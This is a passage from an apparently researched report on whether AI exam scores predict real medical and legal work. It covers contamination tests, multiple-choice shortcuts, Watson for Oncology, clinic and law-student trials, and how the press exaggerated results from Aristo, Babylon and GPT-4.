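| Change | GPT-5: new errors | GPT-5: estimated score | Gemini 3 Flash: new errors | Gemini 3 Flash: estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.9% | – | 87.4% |
| Synonyms | 3 | 81.0% | 8 | 79.3% |
| One irrelevant sentence added | 4 | 80.0% | 7 | 80.3% |
| Several irrelevant sentences added | 5 | 79.1% | 8 | 79.3% |
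| Options in a different order | 4 | 80.0% | 5 | 82.4% |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 79.1% | 7 | 80.3% |
| All options irrelevant except "none of above" | 12 | 72.2% | 8 | 79.3% |

All of these estimates are above the pass mark, and they are probably too low. Ul Haq and Cabot changed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the scores could only go down. If they had also changed the questions that GPT-5 missed, it would presumably have answered some of those correctly. GPT-5 also gives slightly different answers each time, so it might have got a few of the 86 questions wrong even without the changes.

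Chance could explain most of GPT-5's small losses from the first five changes. It is unlikely that either model had merely memorized the letters of the correct options, since reordering the options would then have caused many more errors. But swapping a few words for synonyms is a weak test of memorization in general, because a model that has seen a question and its answer many times could easily recognize a slightly reworded version.

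GPT-5 had more trouble with "none of the above." It chose an irrelevant option in about one in seven cases, even though it had answered the original questions correctly. Someone who knew the subject would rarely do that, unless some of the "irrelevant" options were more plausible than intended.

The study also found problems with the exams. All 60 models missed the same 15 questions, including one about a typical input device for games. The options are a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick, and the official answer is the touch screen. Many people who play video games would probably get this wrong too.

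### New questions and old ones

The most direct way to rule out memorization is to use questions that nobody had published when the model's training data ended. The difficulty is that the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. If human candidates took both exams, researchers can use their results to adjust for this:

effect of contamination ≈ (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

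Suppose a model scores 90% on an old exam and 80% on a new one, while the average candidate scores 70% and 64%. The new exam is about six points harder for people, so contamination might explain the other four points of the model's drop. This assumes that the same things make an exam harder for people and for models, which is only partly true.

The adjustment would have been useful for the Polish procurement exam, on which GPT-4.1 did much worse than it had on questions from earlier years. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could a harder exam or a search system chosen to suit the old questions.

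Another approach is to write a new version of an existing test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI published results on GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic word problems written to match the widely used GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, a sign that they had learned the old ones too well. The strongest models did about equally well on both, so contamination could not explain much of their success.

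Exams from different years can sometimes settle the matter even when researchers publish only a combined score. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models of 2025 on Japan's national medical exams from 2019 and 2025, a total of 793 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% overall, and Grok-4 had the lowest score, 95.6%. That is about 35 wrong answers. If the two exams were about the same length and all 35 errors were on the 2025 exam, Grok-4 would still have scored

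1 − 35/397 ≈ 91%

on the newer one. So memorizing the 2019 exam can't account for these results. How far the 2025 exam was new to the models depends on when each one's training data ended.

Researchers can also test for memorization without writing new questions. In a 2024 experiment, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four models test questions with either the right answer printed as all four options, A to D, or no options at all. The models had to give the letter of the correct option in the original test, which only a model that remembered the original could do reliably. They did slightly better than always guessing the most common letter in one case, and no better in the others.

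This rules out one kind of memorization, in which the model has learned the question together with the letter of its answer. A model that has memorized the answer "luster", but not that it was option C, would also fail. The models tested were older and weaker, so the result doesn't show what later ones have memorized.

### Taking away the options

People who use a language model rarely give it four possible answers. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations with ChatGPT in which only about 7% of requests were of that kind. A test without answer options is therefore closer to normal use, and it also removes any clues the options might contain.

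Some loss is inevitable, because a model that doesn't know the answer can no longer guess. Raman and colleagues estimated this by running the usual correction for guessing backward. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% of the questions right without options. If it had known exactly those answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score would have been

0.773 + (1 − 0.773) / 4 ≈ 83%

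Nearly all the reasoning models in the study scored over 90% when given answer options. If o3 did too, at least seven points of its score came from something better than blind guessing, such as eliminating options or trying each one in an equation. Choosing the option closest to its own wrong answer explains only some of this, since the reasoning models did that in about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them.

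For most large models, the gap between the two formats was 30 to 40 points. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because a program compared the answers with the official ones and rejected numbers that were given too precisely and were slightly off. The program also couldn't mark many answers written in ordinary language, so the comparison mainly covers questions with short or numerical answers.

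Marking of free answers has improved. Chandak and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the official one. To check this method, people marked 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The best marking models agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. Marking models did worse when they judged an answer without seeing the official one, and most of the strongest models' mistakes favored the candidate.

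GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake with the Polish legal judgments, even though it had a correct analysis to compare them with. The judgments were long and could go wrong in many places, whereas the answers in Chandak and colleagues' study were short, so their method doesn't solve the problem of marking essays.

When models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by over 20%, and the best models in the study got about 60%. The models' ranking also changed. Some models used mostly for conversation moved up, while several open models with good multiple-choice scores moved down. So the format can matter even when the only question is which of two models is better.

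Most exam questions can't be reused without their answer options. "Which of the following is true?" has no answer without them, and many other questions have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard over half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of the remaining questions than of the original set. The fall in scores was therefore measured only on questions with one clear answer, and it may be different for the rest of the exam.

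A simpler compromise is to have the model work out its answer before it sees the options and then choose immediately. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores under these conditions were a good guide to free-answer scores. This works less well for models that always reason before they reply, because they can reason again once they see the options.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* added more than 15,000 questions to an existing benchmark and changed the structure of the questions in four ways to reduce the benefit of guessing. It tested 21 models and also found that the design of the test strongly affected the results.

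### Whether stronger models lose less

When researchers alter questions or write new ones, stronger models generally lose less accuracy. The leading models did about as well on GSM1k as on the older problems. In the medical experiment, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost far less than Llama, which is not a reasoning model. The software-testing study doesn't add much evidence because it altered questions only for its two best models. Of those two, Gemini 3 Flash had the higher original score but made slightly more new errors.

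Removing the question or the options gives less clear results. Larger versions of LLaMA 2 did better on the answer-only test than smaller ones, and in Raman and colleagues' study every reasoning model got more from the options alone than any non-reasoning model did. Stronger models are better at finding information in the options, but they also have more knowledge, so they need that information less often. Among the reasoning models, those that gained the most from the options were mostly small, and o3 gained less because it could answer so many questions without them.

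More reasoning doesn't seem to help models mainly by letting them use clues. In the 2025 answer-only experiment, letting the models reason improved their normal scores in at least 25 of 36 cases, but their answer-only scores in only 15. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason raised its answer-only score only slightly.

### People use tricks too

Students also eliminate options, look for the odd one out and make informed guesses. Chandak and colleagues recount that Frederick Kelly, who introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916, later warned that tests built on them could reduce learning to a search for shortcuts. Average human scores already include whatever students gain from these tactics. If a model gains the same amount, it is fair to compare its score with theirs, even if both overstate what the candidates know.

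This is a good reply if people and models gain about equally, but there is little evidence on whether they do. None of the answer-only experiments described here gave the options to students as well.

One experiment compared models with doctors on questions that neither could have studied for. The researchers invented an organ, the Glianorex, and used language models to write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it in English and French. Models took the test without seeing the textbooks. They averaged 64%, while the doctors scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

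The doctors' result shows that ordinary medical knowledge and exam technique barely helped on these questions. The models must have found clues that the doctors missed, perhaps in the style of the options or in how a plausible description of an organ usually reads. A model could therefore beat doctors on such a test without knowing any more medicine than they do.

The advantage is probably smaller on a real licensing exam. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and models seem to be good at recognizing patterns in each other's writing. Chandak and colleagues' trained model, which wasn't shown the questions, scored 39% on MMLU but 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model. Human examiners also leave clues, but they have had a century of practice at hiding them from students.

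## Whether exam scores carried over to real work

Hospitals and law firms want to know whether a system can help with their work, but even a high score earned without shortcuts or memorized questions shows only that it can answer exam questions. IBM made the best-known early attempt to apply a question-answering system to professional work when it turned its quiz-show system into a tool for advising cancer doctors.

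### Watson for Oncology

The day after Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for it in health care, finance, law and academia. Inside the company, the scientist who had led the project warned against promising too much, according to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train a product called Watson for Oncology. A doctor enters a patient's details and gets a list of treatments, marked green if recommended, orange if worth considering, and red if not recommended.

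MSK's doctors decided which treatment the product should recommend for each kind of patient, whereas the quiz-show system had found and weighed candidate answers itself. The product searched the medical literature only for articles to show alongside the recommendation. This account comes from Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by journalists from the medical news site STAT.

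The journalists watched three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers train the program on bladder cancer. The doctors had to color-code treatments for a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, although there was little evidence for any of the options. Because these cases had no official answers, as quiz questions do, the program learned from the doctors' preferences and not from whether patients lived or died.

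At one hospital in Florida, a nurse typed patients' details into the program, so it didn't have to interpret the medical records, much as Project Halo's programs didn't have to read the chemistry questions.

### What agreement with doctors measures

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology came from agreement studies. Researchers asked the program for advice on a group of patients and counted how often it matched the choice of local specialists. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects many of the results, including these:

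| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| Thailand (past cases, 2017 study) | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

At a hospital in Denmark, doctors agreed with the program in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

The definition of agreement was generous. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* covers 175 patients. The doctors had chosen a treatment Watson marked green for 44% of them and one it marked orange for another 23%, and the study counted both as agreement, for a total of 67%. Agreement fell from 88% for the earliest stage of cancer to 47% for the most advanced. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) also counted both colors when they pooled nine studies in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*.

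Even complete agreement would not show that the program helps patients. If it recommends what the doctors would have done anyway, the patient gets the same treatment, though the doctors may save time. The program can improve a treatment only when it disagrees with the doctors, and an agreement study doesn't show who was right in those cases. When the two agree 93% of the time, the program's recommendations in the other 7% of cases could be improvements, harmless alternatives or dangerous mistakes.

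Low agreement is also hard to interpret. The Danish doctors thought the program relied too heavily on American studies. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't pay for the treatment the program recommended most often for breast cancer.

Some studies, including *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), also looked at patients' prognosis. Such comparisons need to allow for the stage of the cancer. In the colorectal study, the patients on whom Watson and the doctors agreed tended to have earlier-stage cancers, so they would probably have lived longer whatever the program recommended.

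### The internal documents and the replies

In 2017 Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave two internal presentations about the product. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes them. According to the slides, IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, the program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

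Norden largely blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the program on patients they had made up, from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM had given customers the impression that the advice came from real patient data. Norden also thought IBM had designed the agreement studies so that they were unlikely to produce bad results.

MSK replied that the lung cancer recommendation came from a test and that no real patient had received it. It said IBM had started with real patients' records but found hypothetical cases more suitable, partly because old records reflect outdated treatments. This is a reasonable argument for using hypothetical cases, but it doesn't explain why there were so few or why so few doctors wrote them.

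IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). It said it had released 11 updates in the past year, and that its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. The patient and hospital counts measure how widely the products were used, not whether patients benefited. Morris also wrote that the advice had harmed no patients, and Healthcare Dive wrote that none had died from it. STAT had reported only that the documents didn't mention any harm, which is a weaker claim.

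People often cite a second failure, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which began building its own adviser with Watson in 2012 and later shelved it. The University of Texas audited the project. CIO's *Texas hospital struggles to make IBM Watson cure cancer* reports that the center had paid almost $40 million to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. But the auditors looked only at contracts and purchasing, so their findings don't show how good Watson's advice was. The university was still looking for partners for similar work and had not ruled out IBM, according to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*.

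Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which are full of abbreviations, mistakes and differing styles. *Jeopardy!* clues are short and carefully edited, so Watson's success on them was a poor guide to how it would handle a doctor's notes.

IBM and its customers expected so much of the cancer adviser because they read too much into Watson's quiz-show win. That mistake explains less of the bad advice, since the product didn't choose treatments by the method that had won the show. The more direct causes were the small number of cases, the reliance on one hospital, and the decision to sell the product without a clinical trial. IBM had tested its quiz-show system on thousands of held-out clues, but it sold the cancer adviser on much weaker evidence.

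### When the public uses a medical chatbot

Controlled trials give better evidence than the history of one product, because they compare people who have an AI system's help with people who don't. They can also help explain why a system with a high exam score is less useful than expected. The system may lack the ability the work requires. Its users may fail to get good advice from it, or may ignore the advice. The work may also include duties the exam never covered.

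A trial led by the University of Oxford shows how much can go wrong between a model and its user. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, published it with colleagues in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, ten in all, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, for example whether to see a doctor or call an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also gave the same situations directly to the models:

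| Task | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than those using their normal sources.

The gaps in the two rows have different causes. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition when they got the full description, so most of the 60-point gap in the first row arose in the conversations. People left out important details and sometimes didn't take up a model's correct suggestion. In the second row, the models got 44% of the answers wrong on their own, so even a perfect conversation would have left many people with the wrong advice about what to do. Accuracy fell by at least another 12 points when users were involved.

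heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* notes that models like GPT-4o get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge. Those results did predict how well the models would name a condition from a complete description, which is much the same task as an exam question. They didn't predict whether the models would help the public. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that tests with simulated patients didn't predict it either, so developers can't fix the problem just by having one model play the patient for another.

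These models date from 2024. People might also describe their own symptoms more fully than volunteers describe an invented case, and a model that asked more questions could close much of the gap.

### AI advice in African clinics

Health professionals know which details matter, so they should find it easier to use a model well. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a system called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

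Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits (the paper gives a total of 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579). Independent doctors, who didn't know which officers had AI Consult, then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it.

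Korom and colleagues estimated that the system prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. That makes it possible to work out roughly how common such errors were without it:

reduction = 1 / 13.9 ≈ 7.2 percentage points

error rate without AI ≈ 7.2 / 0.127 ≈ 57%

The share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. This is a useful improvement, but nearly half of the visits still had a treatment error.

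Nobody could have predicted the size of the effect from GPT-4o's exam scores, because the effect depended so much on how Penda introduced the system. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Many officers were leaving red warnings unresolved. Penda then kept the same model but made the system faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. After that, treatment errors fell by 13%.

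OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, but a more basic limitation is that the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of the patients gave no answer.

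*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewing notes gives a reliable picture. Community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each patient, got a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

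Doctors who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the health workers' original plans. The model's comments lowered this by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Yet the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also rated the plans for 59 patients, using the written notes and test results. The researchers had picked cases in which the clinic doctors saw serious potential harm or a large change between the two plans, so these patients were not typical.

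| Problem found | Outside doctors: original plans | Change with AI | Clinic doctors: original plans | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

None of the clinic doctors' changes was statistically significant, while all three of the outside doctors' changes were. The outside doctors had more training and may still have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the outside doctors expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model suggested. Still, laboratory tests also showed no clear benefit. The model's comments led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections, without a significant increase in the number of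 cases found.

In Nigeria the model's advice was part of the problem. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the clinic doctor's as toward it. Missing information explains some of this, since the advice improved when the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had noted. But the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The health workers didn't correct for the weak advice, because they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which recommendations to follow.

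Penda's clinics later hosted a randomized trial that followed patients for two weeks. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues compared 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had AI Consult with 4,654 whose officers didn't. As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

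After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't rule out an effect. Most of these patients recover anyway, so even a large reduction in failures would affect only a few patients in a thousand.

This trial also showed that clinical officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A model with a higher exam score would not have changed much if officers had treated its warnings the same way.

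### Legal work by students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports one of the first randomized trials of GPT-4 in realistic professional work. Law students did legal tasks with or without the model, and graders didn't know who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

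That would be surprising if GPT-4 had really been in the top 10% on the bar exam. It fits better with Martínez's much lower estimate for the written parts, because an assistant that writes no better than a typical candidate can't add much to a good student's work. In this case, an exam score was a fairly good guide when compared with the right group of people.

Stronger systems helped more. Schwarcz and other researchers had 127 students complete six assignments using OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both systems substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the six.

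Using o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also introduced hallucinations, which are false statements or references that a model makes up. Students who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, made about as many of these errors as students with no AI. Part of Vincent AI's benefit therefore came from having the right documents, which a model taking a bar exam doesn't usually have.

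A 2026 experiment with about 100 students tested whether people learn less when AI does part of the work. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* explains that the students combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo, and that one group used AI at key stages. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and that using it early did not reduce the students' later understanding of the law.

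Training may matter as much in law as coaching did at Penda. PulseAugur's *GenAI training boosts legal analysis productivity* summarizes a study of 164 law students. Those given AI without training wrote shorter answers and made more errors. After brief training, students used the AI more and produced better work.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Lawyers need to cite laws and past cases, and a made-up citation can get them into trouble with a judge. The multiple-choice half of the bar exam doesn't test citation, since candidates only choose a letter. DescrybeLM's perfect score on the practice exam therefore doesn't show how often its citations are wrong.

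In *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured such errors directly. They put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest companies in the field, and had people check the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, without access to a legal database, did so on 43%.

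The researchers included questions built on false assumptions, which probably made the error rates higher than in everyday use, and the tools have changed since then. But a lawyer who relied on the vendors' advertising or on a model's bar exam result would have had no warning that errors were this common. Looking up sources helped, but the tools could still pick the wrong case or misstate what a case said.

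### Tests built from professional tasks

Giving AI systems the work itself is a more direct test. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a study that compared AI tools with lawyers at drafting contracts. The tools took seconds per task, compared with nearly 13 minutes for the lawyers. When the instructions called for a 10% penalty, every tool wrote 10%, while one lawyer wrote 9%.

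Another task required combining a template, a list of agreed terms and some emails. The human lawyer copied all the company details correctly from a screenshot, but every AI draft got some wrong or left some out. Copying names from a screenshot is too easy to be worth testing on a bar exam, but a contract that names the wrong company may be useless. Davis had made much the same complaint about science exams.

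OpenAI's GDPval, published in autumn 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's result with a person's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That same autumn, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best AI agent produced work that a client would have accepted on 2.5% of the projects.

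Leading models of the time were already close to the maximum on many exams, so exam scores did not predict the large gap between these two results. The tests differ in subject and length, and many of the freelance projects needed specialized software or a large set of finished files. Knowing the subject is of little help to a model that can't produce or check such files.

Both results are old for this field. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 before the end of 2025. GDPval tasks also include everything the model needs at the start, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client wants and notice when the instructions are wrong.

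## How the press and the public read exam results

Most people who ask an AI system for medical or legal advice haven't read the research on it. They may have seen a headline about an exam, or asked the system a few questions and judged it by the answers. The announcements about a British medical chatbot in 2018, Aristo in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 are documented well enough to trace each result from the researchers to the headlines. Experiments with volunteers give some idea of what people conclude from individual answers.

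### Aristo and the eighth graders

In their abstract, Clark and colleagues on the Aristo team stated the main limit of their result. They claimed a score of over 90% only on the "nondiagram, multiple choice" questions, which make up about a quarter of the exam.

The New York Times headlined its article on Aristo "A Breakthrough for A.I. Technology: Passing an 8th-Grade Science Test". In the opening paragraphs, which Slashdot's *A Breakthrough for AI Technology* quotes, the newspaper reported that Aristo had "passed the test with room to spare". It did not mention until further down that Aristo could take only multiple-choice tests and that the institute had removed every question with a picture or diagram. That later passage appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *A Breakthrough for A.I. Technology*, a repost of the article.

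Other outlets made the claim stronger. The Week's *Artificial intelligence is now as smart as an 8th grader* summarized the Times article. It kept the words "multiple choice" but did not mention the missing diagrams, and it opened by saying that Aristo had "just proved" it was smarter than an eighth grader. Fast Company wrote in its headline that the program "may be smarter than an eighth grader". Neither comparison came from the researchers, who had compared marks on selected questions.

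Some coverage described the limits of Aristo's result accurately, so readers could easily find out what it had done if they looked beyond the headlines. GeekWire printed the limits under its chart of Aristo's scores and quoted the team's statement that the result was "only a step on the long road" to a machine with a deep understanding of science. TechTalks' *An AI algorithm passed a science test. Here’s what you should know* listed the exaggerated headlines and explained that a student would have had to read the diagrams and write answers as well as know the material.

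### Babylon's 81%

In June 2018 the British company Babylon Health announced that its chatbot had scored above the pass mark on the MRCGP, the final exam for trainee general practitioners (family doctors). The chatbot used a network of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, not a language model. The probabilities in the network came partly from health statistics and partly from doctors' estimates.

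The headlines varied in how much they committed to:

- Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018) attributed the claim to the company.
- The BBC did the same with "Babylon claims its chatbot beats GPs at medical exam", which NHFT Libraries' *Babylon claims its chatbot beats GPs at medical exam* (2018) reproduces.
- Forbes stated it as a fact, "This AI Just Beat Human Doctors On A Clinical Exam", according to Stanford Medicine 25's *AI to Complement*.

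The strong wording began with Babylon's own press release, which Scientific Computing World printed as *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*. Babylon wrote that its AI had scored 81% "in sitting the exam for the first time", against an average pass mark of 72%. It also mentioned that it had selected questions on diagnosis from public sources and preparation materials, which means the AI had not sat the exam itself.

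Babylon's own paper gives a more modest account. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, used 15 practice cases for the exam's knowledge test and 36 for its clinical skills test. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the system's top three suggestions, which happened in 13 and 27 cases. The figure of 81% isn't in the paper, but it matches the average of the two percentages:

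(13/15 + 27/36) / 2 = (86.7% + 75.0%) / 2 ≈ 81%

Counting every case equally gives 40 out of 51, or 78%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That margin is too wide to establish that the system's true score was above 72%.

Allowing three suggestions matters even more. Razzaki and colleagues also gave 30 cases from an earlier study to both the chatbot and three doctors, and the winner depended on the scoring:

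| Right condition | Babylon | Doctors' average |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| Among the top three | 96.7% | 90.3% |

Within days of the announcement, Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, pointed out that press reports were comparing the chatbot's three suggestions with the marks of exam candidates, who presumably had to give one answer. Coiera also objected that Babylon had left out cases its system wasn't built to handle, while doctors taking an exam can't skip the topics they don't know.

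Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that their result didn't show that the system could pass the full exam. Babylon left this out of its press release, along with the number of cases and the three suggestions.

The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, replied before the company had presented its results. HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018) quotes the College's vice chair, Martin Marshall, who objected that revision materials don't necessarily represent the range and standard of the real questions. He added that the exam has three parts, which also test decision-making and communication with patients, and called the comparison with the average candidate "dubious".

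In response, Babylon called the College "completely off the mark", and its medical director accused it of defending a "financially self-interested status quo" (Jackson 2018, *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive*). Both sides had interests to protect, since Babylon was selling its service and the College represents GPs and had already criticized the company for taking the easier patients. But the College was largely right about the exam, and Babylon's own researchers had conceded its main point.

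The College objected so early that many readers saw its objection together with the claim. MobiHealthNews called the test a "simulated version" of the exam. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported the College's doubts about the questions but described the 72% as the average mark of real doctors. It was a pass mark, the minimum a candidate needs, so the average doctor may well have scored higher. The College made a similar mistake when it disputed whether the chatbot had beaten "the average MRCGP candidate", since Babylon had no figures for the average candidate's score.

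### How far the bar exam correction traveled

Press reports repeated GPT-4's bar exam percentile without the most important detail, which group of test-takers it was based on. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* compared the model with "test-takers" and attributed the figure to Katz and Bommarito. LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) put the top 10% in its headline. Neither article mentioned that the comparison was probably with February candidates.

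The 90th-percentile figure soon appeared in general commentary. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a 2023 newspaper article in which Keller cited it as an example of how advanced ChatGPT had become.

Martínez posted the first version of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* on May 18, 2023, nine weeks after GPT-4's launch. Reuters covered the dispute that year, but several other outlets reported it only after a journal published the paper in March 2024, when the original figure had already circulated for a year.

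Some of the reports also contained new errors. These are the percentiles they gave for GPT-4:

| Comparison | Martínez | Alexander | Tech Brew | Live Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th | – | 69th | 69th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | about 60th | "slightly lower" | 48th |
| First-time candidates, written parts | 42nd | about 40th | – | 15th |

Alexander (2024) reported the figures correctly for the New York State Bar Association in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. But Live Science reported the percentiles among people who had passed the exam as percentiles among first-time takers. Its readers would have thought that GPT-4 wrote worse than 85% of first-time takers, when Martínez's estimate was 58%.

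Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* had the percentiles roughly right but mistook GPT-4's total score of 297 for its multiple-choice score. OpenAI declined to comment on the story. Fast Company Middle East reported that Katz and colleagues hadn't given a percentile, so OpenAI might have calculated it alone. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out that a footnote to their draft did give one.

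Even some research papers still repeat the original claim despite the correction. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits GPT-4 with a score in the "upper 10%", as does the 2026 study of nuclear reactor exams. Some specialists were still missing the correction three years later, though a few examples can't show what share of readers saw it.

### What people infer from one answer

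People also try a system themselves and infer from its answers how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

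For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't change how well they expected the model to do at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore searched for pairs that did affect people's estimates and trained BERT to predict when people would change them. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so people probably learn more from a model's errors than from its successes.

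Vafa and colleagues then used these predictions to study what happens when people rely on a model only where they trust it. If b is a person's confidence that the model will be right, a question scores

b, if the model answers correctly

α × (1 − b), if it answers wrongly

The weight α depends on how confident, t, the person needs to be before relying on the model:

α = t / (1 − t)

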